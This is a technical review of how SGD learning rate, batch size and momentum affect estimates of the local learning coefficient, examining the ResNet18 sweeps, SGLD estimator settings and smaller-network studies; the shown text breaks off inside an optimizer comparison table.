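# How learning rate, batch size and momentum affect the estimated local learning coefficient of networks trained by SGD

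## What the local learning coefficient measures and which training settings count as noise

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a measure of error averaged over examples. Many choices of parameter values usually give a similarly low loss, because parts of a large network can change with little or no effect on the loss. Researchers call this degeneracy. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the degeneracy around a particular trained network, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

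Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC) in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapting it from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings describe the same behaviour. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and obtained lower LLC estimates when they raised the learning rate, shrank the batch size or increased the momentum. All three changes make SGD noisier. Noisier training may therefore lead networks to more degenerate parameters, or only to parameters at which the estimation procedure gives a lower value.

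### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Let w stand for the full list of d parameters, L(w) for the loss, and w* for a local minimum of the loss. Choose a small tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of the region around w* in which the loss stays below L(w*) + δ. As the tolerance shrinks, the region shrinks too, and in the simplest case it does so by a power law:

V(δ) ∝ δ^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. At some minima the volume also includes a power of −log δ, but this factor varies too slowly to affect the exponent. Lau and colleagues informally interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to locate the region after halving an already small tolerance.

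Two of their examples, each with two parameters, show how λ can differ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √δ. Its area is πδ, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the cross has area 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates for small δ, so λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square and the cross covers 19%.

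The disc is the two-dimensional case of a regular model, in which different parameters always give different behaviour and the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum. The low-loss region of a regular model is an ellipsoid. Its half-width in each direction is proportional to √(δ/a), where a is the curvature in that direction, given by an eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). The volume is proportional to the product of the d half-widths, and therefore to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant in front of the power of δ, so a steep bowl and a shallow bowl have the same LLC. This separates the LLC from older measures of how "flat" a minimum is. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the curvature formula for the volume fails once the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, because the second derivatives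 no longer determine the region's shape.

Neural networks have an LLC below d/2, where d is the number of parameters, because their Hessians have zero eigenvalues. When the loss splits into separate terms, one per direction, an ordinary curved direction adds 1/2 to the LLC. A direction along which the loss grows as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one along which the loss never changes adds nothing. The smallest network with this property multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output depends only on the product w₁w₂. If the correct product is 2, every pair with w₁w₂ = 2 is a minimum. The minima therefore form a curve, and the LLC is 1/2, while a regular model with two parameters would have an LLC of 1. Larger networks contain this kind of redundancy throughout.

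Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC, unlike curvature, is unchanged by a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The same change can greatly alter the Hessian's eigenvalues. The proof depends on taking the tolerance to zero. At any fixed tolerance the volume changes with the coordinates, and every practical measurement is made at some finite scale.

The exact LLC is known for few models, and not for any trained image classifier. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the main families for which it is known, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them).

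The coefficient matters to statisticians because it helps determine how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to each region of parameter space. The learner weights parameters by how well they explain the data, and the minus logarithm of a region's total (unnormalized) probability is its free energy, F. For n training examples, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the leading terms as F ≈ nL + λ log n, where L is the training loss at the optimal parameter and λ is the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues apply the same expansion to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability, so a more degenerate minimum, which has a lower λ, can hold more probability than one that fits the data better. With 50,000 examples, log n is about 10.8, so to this order an LLC lower by 100 makes up for a loss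 higher by about 0.022 per example.

SGD does not draw parameters from this Bayesian distribution. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC's role in what a model tends to learn has been rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also notes that the Bayesian distribution concentrates on the most degenerate optimal parameters, but that there is little reason in advance to expect training methods to prefer them.

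### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is hopeless, so Lau and colleagues measure how much the loss rises under random perturbations of w*:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here λ̂ is the LLC estimate, L is the training loss, and E is an average over parameters w drawn with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). This density favours parameters with low loss that lie close to w*. The product nβ acts as an inverse temperature, so increasing it clusters the samples more tightly at low loss. Increasing the localization strength γ keeps them closer to w*.

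A short calculation shows why the formula gives the exponent λ. If V(δ) grows as δ^λ, its derivative, the density of parameter space at height h above the minimum loss, is proportional to h^(λ−1). Ignoring the spring term that keeps samples near the trained parameters, sampling weights each height by exp(−nβh). The product of these two factors is a gamma distribution for h, up to normalization, with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

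This argument would work at any sufficiently large nβ if one had the population loss, the average over all possible data. An experimenter has only the loss on n examples, which fluctuates around the population loss. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, the sampled average of nL still equals the loss term plus λ log n, up to a fluctuation of order √(log n). The estimate of λ divides by log n, so its error shrinks slowly, like 1/√(log n). In practice, β need not be 1/log n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same formula and lists β among the settings that the experimenter picks.

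To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at w* and repeats the update

Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of m examples and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with unit variance in every direction. The first term moves the walk downhill, the second pulls it back towards w*, and the noise pushes it around. The experimenter discards the early part of the walk and averages the loss over the rest.

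The estimator settings are therefore the step size ε, the SGLD batch size m, the chain length (the number of steps), the localization strength γ and the effective inverse temperature nβ. None of them is a training setting, although SGLD has a step size and a batch size just as SGD does. Their effects are easiest to follow for a single direction in which the loss is a parabola with curvature a. The exact average over the sampling density then gives that direction a contribution of

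½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

to the estimate. When a is far above γ/(nβ), the contribution is close to 1/2, the correct value. When a is far below it, the contribution is close to zero, although a true parabola, however shallow, adds 1/2 to the LLC. With 50,000 examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, nβ is about 4,620 and the changeover sits at a curvature of about 0.0002. An LLC estimate thus behaves somewhat like a count of the directions steeper than a threshold. Two networks with identical LLCs can receive different estimates if one has more of its curvatures below that threshold.

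Raising nβ lowers the threshold and keeps the samples closer to w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a larger nβ reduces bias but increases sampling variance, while too small a value may let the walk cross into another basin, so that the estimate is no longer local. A larger γ also keeps the walk from wandering, but Lau and colleagues warn that it can dominate the gradient of the loss and make the estimate insensitive to the local geometry. For difficult cases they suggest γ values between 1 and 10.

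Step size and chain length together determine how much of the region the walk explores. Starting from w*, the spread of the samples in a direction of curvature a approaches its final size over roughly 1/(ε(nβa + γ)) steps, so shallow directions take longest. If the chain stops too soon, the estimate is too low and depends on curvature, because an underexplored direction contributes in proportion to its curvature instead of a fixed 1/2. A larger ε reduces the number of steps needed, but if it is too large, the walk overshoots in the steepest directions, which inflates the estimate or makes the computation overflow. Lau and colleagues regard ε as the most important setting and advise lengthening the chain until the loss along it stops rising.

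Minibatch gradients add noise to SGLD that the sampling theory does not include. The ratio of this noise's variance to that of the intended noise scales as ε(nβ)²/m, where ε is the step size and m is the SGLD batch size, so a larger batch or a smaller step reduces it.

Lau and colleagues' estimates of the local learning coefficient are close to the true values for deep linear networks, where the true values are known from theory. No theorem explains this accuracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that degenerate losses of this kind violate the assumptions behind the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD.

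The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss and is at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby. A training run ends when its budget of steps runs out, and its endpoint, the parameters at which it stops, may not be a minimum. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges that parameters taken from training typically violate the condition, but reports stable estimates when the localization is strong enough. Stable estimates are not necessarily correct, however. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, treats the formula's output away from a minimum as a response to perturbations of a certain size, not as an LLC estimate. Cai shows that the output is negative on a slope with no curvature, whereas an LLC cannot be negative.

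### How three training settings combine into one noise scale

Each step of SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a minibatch of B randomly chosen training examples and subtracts η times this gradient from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. The optimizer noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient over the full training set. If the gradient has variance F across examples (a covariance matrix when there is more than one parameter), then averaging over B examples gives this noise a variance of F/B. Each step multiplies the noise by η, which adds noise of variance η²F/B to the parameters.

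Comparing different learning rates fairly requires a common clock, since a larger η also carries the parameters further down the average gradient at each step. Let training time be the number of steps multiplied by η. One unit of training time then takes 1/η steps, and because the errors of successive steps are independent, their variances add:

(1/η) × η²F/B = (η/B) F

Momentum makes each gradient act more than once. The algorithm keeps a running sum v of past gradients g, updating it by v ← μv + g and then moving the parameters by −ηv. A gradient therefore pushes with full strength at first, then with strength μ, then μ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1−μ). Over many steps this amounts to replacing η with an effective learning rate of η/(1−μ), and the noise per unit of training time becomes proportional to

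η / (B(1−μ))

This is the noise scale, which Smith and Le (2017) derive in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* by treating SGD as the discrete version of a stochastic differential equation. Their expression also includes a factor of n, the size of the training set, which is constant in any experiment on one data set. Without momentum, their more exact form is η(n/B − 1), which is zero when the batch is the whole training set, as it should be. For a batch of 1,024 out of 50,000 examples, subtracting the 1 lowers the value by only about 2%.

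The derivation assumes that the gradient error is Gaussian and that steps are small enough for the continuous equation to hold. Smith and Le examined the gradient of one weight in a small network at the start of training. Its distribution had two peaks across single examples but was nearly Gaussian across batches of 30. The small-step assumption stopped holding in their network at a learning rate of about 3. Within these limits, the formula predicted their results well. On a shallow network for recognizing handwritten digits, the batch size that gave the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, and it was proportional to 1/(1−μ) when they varied the momentum μ. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether LLC estimates depend on the three settings only through the noise scale.

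When Smith and Le compared learning rates, they trained for 10,000/η steps, so every run had the same training time, measured as learning rate times number of steps. If a sweep fixes the number of steps instead, training time changes with the learning rate. The following calculation compares three changes that each multiply the noise scale by ten.

| Change, with the number of steps fixed | Noise scale | Training time, steps × η/(1−μ) | Examples processed |
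|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | ×10 | ×10 | unchanged |
| Batch size ten times smaller | ×10 | unchanged | ÷10 |
| Momentum raised from 0 to 0.9 | ×10 | ×10 | unchanged |

When the number of training steps is fixed, changing the learning rate or momentum changes the amount of training as well as the noise. Changing the batch size comes closest to changing only the noise, though smaller batches also mean fewer passes through the data.

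### A lower estimate and a lower coefficient

Anyone with the code can check whether noisier training lowers the LLC estimate, since the estimate is the output of a procedure. But the estimate can fall even when the LLC itself, which describes the geometry of the loss around the parameters that training reaches, does not. A difference between estimates that reflects no difference between the LLCs is an estimator artifact.

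The formula suggests two ways that SGD noise could lower the estimate. The formula subtracts the loss at the endpoint, L(w*). Noise can keep SGD above the bottom of its basin, which raises L(w*) and lowers the estimate, even if a quieter run would have settled into the same basin. Noise could also steer SGD towards gentler curvature. The curvature in more directions would then be below the threshold γ/(nβ), and the estimate would fall with no change in the exponent.

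The Bayesian theorem doesn't support the claim about the LLC itself either. Smith and Le show that SGD would follow the same kind of equation as Langevin sampling, with a temperature proportional to the noise scale, if the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. Real minibatch noise varies with both direction and position. Testing the claim requires a network whose LLC can be derived from theory, or at least an estimate made at the bottom of the basin rather than at the endpoint.

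## The ResNet18 sweeps of learning rate, batch size and momentum

Most of the direct evidence that noisier training lowers the LLC estimate comes from the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues. ResNet18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. They trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each sweep, they varied one training setting and kept the others fixed. At regular checkpoints, they recorded the training loss and test accuracy, and estimated the LLC by running SGLD from the current parameters.

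In these sweeps, noisier training came with lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used on its own to distinguish those networks. The paper attributes the pattern to implicit regularization, the tendency of a training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Lau and colleagues first released the paper under a different title and with more emphasis on the mathematics. Their September 2024 revision contains the full settings of the sweeps. Its abstract matches that of the version they published in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning.

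### The design of the sweeps

The three main sweeps used these settings. The last two rows repeat the learning-rate and batch-size sweeps with a momentum of 0.9.

| Sweep | Values | Fixed settings | Training steps | Steps between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | B = 512, μ = 0 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | η = 0.01, μ = 0 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
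| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | η = 0.05, B = 512 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate, with momentum | the same five | B = 512, μ = 0.9 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size, with momentum | the same seven | η = 0.01, μ = 0.9 | 100,000 | 2,500 |

Because the number of steps is fixed, every run in the learning-rate sweep makes 307 passes through the training images, and every run in the momentum sweep makes 205. In the batch-size sweep, the number of passes rises from 32 at B = 16 to 2,048 at B = 1,024.

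Lau and colleagues modelled the experiments on *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), by Dherin, Munn, Rosca and Barrett. That paper tracked geometric complexity, a measure of how sharply a network's output changes with its input, in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its learning-rate sweep used the same five learning rates, batch size and number of steps as Lau and colleagues' sweep, with three random seeds. Its batch-size sweep used a learning rate of 0.2, twenty times the value Lau and colleagues chose. Their batch-size sweep was therefore much less noisy. Its noisiest run, at B = 16, had only about three times the noise scale of the least noisy run in the 2022 sweep.

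*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) had already reported part of this result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using the same five learning rates and a batch size of 512. At higher learning rates, test accuracy was higher and the training path followed shallower slopes of the loss surface. The paper compared runs at the point where each reached its highest test accuracy, which is less arbitrary than a fixed stopping time. These runs support the link between learning rate and accuracy, but the slope of the loss is a different quantity from the LLC.

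Test accuracy stays below about 80% in the sweeps by Lau and colleagues. ResNet18 usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 when trained with random crops and flips and a learning rate that is lowered towards the end. The paper describes neither practice for these runs. The results therefore concern plain SGD at a constant learning rate, which does not reduce the optimizer noise towards the end of training.

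### Estimator settings and removed estimates

For all five sweeps, Lau and colleagues used an SGLD step size of ε = 2×10⁻⁷, an SGLD batch size of m = 2,048 and a localization strength of γ = 1. Each chain ran for 3,000 steps in the learning-rate and momentum sweeps and 2,500 in the batch-size sweeps. They discarded the first 90% of each chain, so each estimate averages the loss over the last 300 or 250 steps.

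For each sweep, they chose these settings from one calibration run and applied them to every checkpoint of every network so that the estimates would be comparable. They recommend adjusting the step size so that the average acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95. This is the probability that an exact version of the sampler would accept a proposed step, and a low value indicates numerical error.

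Using the same settings for every network removes one source of difference between the estimates, but another remains because the right step size depends on the curvature around the endpoint, which training noise may change. A step size that suits the calibration network could be too large at a sharper endpoint or too small to explore a flatter one well. The paper shows loss traces and acceptance probabilities for deep linear networks, where acceptance rates varied widely under shared settings, but it shows neither for ResNet18.

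Some chains returned negative estimates or diverged, and the researchers removed these cases by hand. They describe the cases as rare enough to leave the curves unchanged and only widen the error bars. The paper gives no count for each training setting, so the possible bias has to come from reasoning about the causes:

- A negative estimate means that the walk found a lower loss than at its starting point. This is more likely when optimizer noise has held the endpoint above the bottom of its basin, so removing negative estimates would tend to raise the average for noisy runs.
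- If quieter training ends at sharper parameters, where chains diverge more easily, removing divergent chains would tend to lower the average for quiet runs, because the chains closest to diverging give inflated estimates.

Both removals would then weaken the reported trend, so they are an unlikely explanation for it.

Each setting had five random seeds, which changed the initial parameters, the order of training and the SGLD noise, but not the data or the split between training and test images. The plots show 95% confidence intervals, which the plotting library Seaborn computes by resampling the five values. Resampling so few values gives intervals that are too narrow. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the real coverage is about 85%, calculated from the standard formulas. Two curves whose bands just separate are therefore weaker evidence of a difference than they would be with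 true 95% intervals.

The paper reports 208 runs, but the design, including two sweeps of L2 regularization, has 46 settings with five seeds each, which would make 230. Four settings appear in two sweeps each, and counting them once would give 210. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the trend, but it is unclear whether those four settings were run separately for each sweep.

### The size of the differences

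Lau and colleagues report the ResNet18 estimates only as curves, so the next table gives the approximate span of the estimates in each sweep, read from the axis labels. It also lists the noise scale η/(B(1−μ)) of every run, in units of its value at η = 0.005, B = 512 and μ = 0, which is about 9.8×10⁻⁶.

| Sweep | Noise scale of each run | Range | LLC estimates, approximate span |
|---|---|---|---|
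| Learning rate | 1, 2, 10, 20, 40 | 40-fold | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Batch size, from 1,024 down to 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 64-fold | 0 to 8,000 |
| Momentum | 10, 11, 12.5, 14, 17, 20, 25, 33, 50, 100 | 10-fold | 1,000 to 7,000 |
| Learning rate, with μ = 0.9 | 10, 20, 100, 200, 400 | 40-fold | 0 to 6,000 |
| Batch size, with μ = 0.9 | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | 64-fold | 0 to 6,000 |

These spans cover all settings and all checkpoints, so they combine the effect of the training setting with changes during training. They give only an upper bound on the gap between two settings at the end of training. The estimates vary by thousands, which is large compared with their values.

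Raising momentum from 0 to 0.5 only doubles the noise scale, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. Six of the ten momentum settings therefore have noise scales within a factor of two of one another. If the estimate depends smoothly on the noise scale, the curves for these six should lie close together, and with five seeds some could easily appear in the wrong order. The runs with momentum between 0.6 and 0.9 are a much stronger test of the ordering. Lau and colleagues describe the overall pattern as consistent but give no rank correlation or significance test for the order of the curves.

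The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss during SGLD sampling. Here nβ is about 4,620, so an estimate of 2,000 means that the loss rose by about 0.43 on average, and an estimate of 8,000 means that it rose by about 1.7. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. If SGLD moved a network from zero loss to that level, the estimate would be about 10,600.

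The walks thus raise the trained networks' loss considerably. Near the top of the plotted range, the perturbed networks have a loss not far below that of guessing. These estimates therefore describe how the networks respond to perturbations that raise the loss by tenths of a unit or more. This is far from the limit that defines the LLC, in which the tolerated increase in loss goes to zero. Networks that respond differently to these large perturbations could still have the same LLC.

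The same conversion shows how much a nonzero training loss at the endpoint affects the estimate. In the momentum sweep, the highest training loss at any checkpoint is roughly 0.15. Subtracting a loss of that size lowers the estimate by about 700, while the estimates in the sweep span about 6,000, so most of that span must come from differences in the loss after perturbation. In the learning-rate and batch-size sweeps without momentum, the highest training losses are about 0.8 and 1.25, which lower the estimate by roughly 3,700 and 5,800. Differences in the estimate at checkpoints with losses that high are weak evidence about degeneracy.

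For this reason, late checkpoints give better evidence than early ones. The early comparison is especially uneven in the batch-size sweep. At the first estimate, after 2,500 steps, a network trained with B = 16 has processed 40,000 images, less than one pass through the data, while one trained with B = 1,024 has made 51 passes. The paper observes that the training loss has fallen to zero, which is true of most runs, and its argument is strongest for those. Using many checkpoints doesn't add much statistical strength, because successive checkpoints come from the same five networks.

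Lau and colleagues cannot calibrate their LLC estimates for ResNet18 as they did for deep linear networks, because the true LLC of ResNet18 is not known. They find the estimates useful for comparing models in a shared context where only one factor varies. This is more cautious than the paper's introduction, which describes common training choices as effectively controlling the LLC. Even a relative comparison requires the estimator to make similar errors on the networks being compared, and the sweeps do not test whether it does.

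### Whether one noise variable orders the runs

If the noise scale fully determines the result, runs with equal noise scales should give equal LLC estimates, whichever setting produced the noise. The sweeps contain several sets of runs that could test this prediction. The best is a set of three with B = 512 and a noise scale of 20:

- η = 0.1 without momentum
- η = 0.05 with μ = 0.5
- η = 0.01 with μ = 0.9

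All three have an effective learning rate of 0.1, so at 20,000 steps they match in both training time and number of images processed. Their SGLD settings are also identical. Any consistent difference between their estimates would have to come from an effect of momentum that the noise scale omits. A second pair, η = 0.05 without momentum and η = 0.005 with μ = 0.9, allows the same comparison at a noise scale of 10.

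These sets test whether momentum and learning rate are interchangeable, but they don't test the effect of batch size, because B is 512 throughout. To test batch size, one can compare η = 0.005 and B = 512 after 30,000 steps with η = 0.01 and B = 1,024 after 15,000 steps. Both runs have a noise scale of 1, a training time of 150 and about 15.4 million processed images. The match is slightly less exact, because the SGLD chains have 3,000 steps in one case and 2,500 in the other.

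Some settings appear in more than one sweep. For example, the learning-rate and momentum sweeps both include η = 0.05, B = 512 and μ = 0, with identical SGLD settings. If these are separate training runs, the gap between their curves measures the variation from seeds and sampling alone. A difference between matched runs with different momentum would have to exceed that gap to count as evidence against the noise scale.

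Lau and colleagues plot the sweeps in separate panels and do not compare matched runs, but the approximate ranges of the estimates allow a weaker check. The two sweeps that begin at a noise scale of 1 reach estimates of about 8,000, and the three that begin at 10 reach about 6,000 or 7,000. One would expect a difference in this direction if a common noise variable ordered all the runs. However, the highest estimate in a sweep may come from any checkpoint, and the axis labels are up to 2,000 apart.

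The same pattern would appear if the effective learning rate mattered and the batch size did not. The two sweeps that reach 8,000 have the lowest effective learning rates, 0.005 and 0.01, while the other three start at 0.05 or 0.1. The spans therefore can't separate an effect of optimizer noise from an effect of how far each step moves the parameters. The batch-size sweeps can, because they change the noise while the learning rate and momentum stay fixed. This makes them the experiment's most direct evidence for an effect of noise itself, although they have the most unequal exposure to the data.

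Earlier work suggests that the learning rate matters beyond its effect on noise. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* attributes gradient descent's tendency to find regions with shallower slopes to the finite size of its steps, so the effect occurs even without minibatch noise. Raising the learning rate strengthens the effect, but reducing the batch size does not. Two runs with the same noise scale but different learning rates could therefore end at different kinds of parameters.

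Momentum may not be fully interchangeable with learning rate either. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) compares SGD with and without momentum at equal effective learning rates, using ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Momentum gave slightly higher test accuracy, and a small advantage remained after the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at pass 250. The paper attributes the difference to stronger implicit regularization from momentum. With equal batch sizes, such runs have the same noise scale, so the noise scale would not account for everything that affects accuracy. However, the difference was small, and the experiment included no LLC estimates.

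Lau and colleagues also acknowledge that they varied each factor in isolation and did not examine whether the effect of one depends on another. They did run five learning rates at B = 512 and seven batch sizes at η = 0.01 with both μ = 0 and μ = 0.9, which provides part of the data for such an analysis. They report that the runs with μ = 0.9 support very similar conclusions, so the trends in learning rate and batch size persist after a tenfold increase in noise scale. However, the sweeps vary batch size only at η = 0.01, so they cannot show whether a smaller batch has the same effect at η = 0.2.

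### L2 regularization at a fixed noise scale

Lau and colleagues also lowered the LLC estimate without changing the noise scale, by adding an L2 penalty, α‖w‖², to the loss. This penalty pushes the parameters towards zero. They tried α values of 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 in two sweeps, both with B = 512. One used μ = 0.9, η = 0.0005 and 15,000 steps, and the other used no momentum, η = 0.001 and 50,000 steps. Their noise scales were therefore 1 and 0.2 in the units of the table above. In both sweeps, stronger penalties went with lower estimates.

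A lower estimate therefore does not necessarily mean a higher noise scale. The penalty changes where training ends, and it can also change the gradient variance F, which the noise scale leaves out. The penalties were also unusually strong. The gradient of α‖w‖² is 2αw, so α = 0.01 corresponds to a weight decay of 0.02, forty times the commonly used 0.0005. The largest penalty, α = 0.1, was ten times stronger.

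Estimates from these runs need particular caution because SGD minimized the cross-entropy plus the penalty, but SGLD used the cross-entropy alone. At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the two parts cancel, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is generally not zero. SGLD can then reach a lower cross-entropy than at its starting point, which reduces the estimate even if the surrounding geometry is no more degenerate. A larger α can increase this effect, which would shift the estimates in the same direction as the reported trend.

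The plotted training loss does not show how large this effect was. It reaches roughly 300 in the sweep with momentum and 600 in the sweep without, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.30. Lau and colleagues evidently included the penalty in the plotted loss, so we can't read the cross-entropy at the endpoint from the plot.

The estimator settings also differed from those in the other sweeps. The SGLD step size was 5×10⁻⁸ and each chain had 2,000 steps, so the product of step size and chain length was one-sixth of its value in the learning-rate sweep. Estimates from the L2 runs are therefore not directly comparable with those from the learning-rate runs. The comparison would be more informative if each network were trained further without the penalty until the cross-entropy settled, and both experiments then used the same SGLD settings.

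## Smaller networks: other sweeps, other optimizers and changes made during training

If noisier training generally lowers the LLC estimate, the ResNet18 trend should reappear in other networks. Four studies of smaller networks offer some evidence, but their results disagree. Two vary the learning rate from the start of training, and the other two mainly compare SGD with a different optimizer. Several of the comparisons also change how far the networks train or what the estimator measures.

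### Learning rate and batch size in other networks

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) ran the sweeps most similar to those on ResNet18. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum of SGD, and also ran experiments with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients.

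With SGD, the learning rate correlated relatively weakly with the final LLC estimate. It correlated more strongly with the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the parameters it can reach. The weak correlation with the LLC estimate weakens the case for a general trend but doesn't rule one out, because a single correlation can miss an effect that reverses direction or appears only at some batch sizes.

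The estimate did correlate with the batch size. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute this to the estimator's own sensitivity to batch size. Their explanation requires the SGLD batch size m to have changed along with the training batch size B, and their list of estimator settings does not include m. A change in m could move the estimate in either direction:

- A smaller m adds minibatch noise to SGLD, which spreads the samples and raises the estimate. With their step size and nβ = n/log n, or about 587, this extra noise would have about 5% of the variance of the intended noise at m = 16, in a direction where the gradient has variance 1 across examples. It would matter mainly in steeper directions.
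- If the software computes nβ from the batch size, as m/log m, a smaller m lowers the estimate. Going from m = 1,024 to m = 64 would divide nβ by 9.6, and the contribution of most directions would shrink almost as much.

The second effect would produce a trend like the ResNet18 one even if every network were identical. The ResNet18 sweeps avoid both problems because they used m = 2,048 for every network.

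The final estimates varied widely across the SGD runs on MNIST, with a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 11.8. In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 networks that differed only in their random initialization. Those estimates ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2 (calculated from the published values). The training settings therefore produced about ten times as much variation as initialization did. If little of the variation across the SGD runs follows the learning rate, most of it must come from batch size, momentum or runs that failed to train properly.

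The standard training was gentle. The 50 networks were trained for 100 passes through the data with η = 0.001 and B = 256, which is about 2,000 steps. Their training time, steps multiplied by η, was about 2, compared with 150 for the slowest run in the ResNet18 learning-rate sweep. Their noise scale was 0.4 times that of the least noisy run in that sweep.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated the LLC every 100 steps and averaged the last ten estimates for the final value. In a run of 2,000 steps, this average covers the second half of training. If the sweeps used the same procedure and a fixed number of passes through the data, runs with larger batches took fewer steps, so their averages included estimates from earlier in training. Batch size could then correlate with the final value merely because the estimate changes during training.

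Each estimate came from a single SGLD chain of 400 draws, with a step size of 10⁻⁵, a localization strength of γ = 100 and no burn-in, so the average included the chain's first steps. By the formulas for a parabola, a direction of curvature 0.17 adds 1/2 to the LLC. With nβ at 587, it would contribute 1/4 to the estimate after a long chain, but only about 0.08 when averaged over the first 400 steps. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the steepest directions, and a learning-rate effect confined to shallower ones would barely change it. The ResNet18 estimates also depend mainly on steep directions, because their SGLD steps were so small, so this dependence cannot by itself explain why the two studies disagree.

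*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a learning-rate effect in the same direction as the ResNet18 trend, but earlier in training. Two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit learned to add two numbers modulo a prime p. In the baseline experiment, p was 53 and the networks trained on 40% of the possible pairs, in batches of 128. Such networks show grokking, meaning that they fit the training pairs early but only much later give correct answers for the remaining pairs. The LLC estimate peaks during this delay and falls as the network begins to generalize. Networks trained with larger learning rates had a lower peak and a smaller average gap between training and validation accuracy over training.

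A lower peak is weaker evidence than a lower estimate at the endpoint, since every network passes through the peak and leaves it. Faster training could also lower the recorded peak by chance. The checkpoints are 100 passes apart, so a network that memorizes for a tenth as long has a tenth as many checkpoints in that phase. If the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 10 is 1.5. The highest recorded estimate could then drop by about one standard deviation even if the LLC along the path were the same.

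Theory gives the LLC of these networks under certain conditions, which is an advantage over ResNet18. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* derives K(3p − 1)/2 for a network with K hidden units that reproduces the correct answers. The formula holds if the solution has no special algebraic structure and the network is not too wide. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, it gives 80,896, only 512 below half the number of parameters.

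The learning rate does not appear in this formula. If it changes the LLC at the endpoint, it must do so by leading training to a special solution, such as one that uses fewer hidden units. According to the same theory, each unit that drops out lowers the LLC by (3p − 1)/2, or 79. Counting the hidden units in use after training at different learning rates would therefore test this without SGLD. The experiments confirm only that the final estimate grows in proportion to p and K. The study treats the absolute size of its estimates as dependent on the estimator settings, which it kept the same for every run.

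When networks grok, the timing of the measurement also matters. Hennick and De Baerdemacker observed sudden jumps in the parameters, the LLC estimate and the accuracy of such networks when the batch size was small enough. Two networks compared at the same step could therefore have different estimates because one had learned faster and already jumped, even if both later reached equally degenerate parameters.

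### Adam, natural gradient descent and entropy-SGD

Changing the optimizer alters more than the amount of noise, so these comparisons test the noise hypothesis less directly. They do show whether a lower estimate generally goes with better performance, as it did in ResNet18. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's MNIST experiments, it did not:

| Optimizer | Mean final LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Mean test accuracy |
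|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 12.5 | 11.8 | 94.1% |
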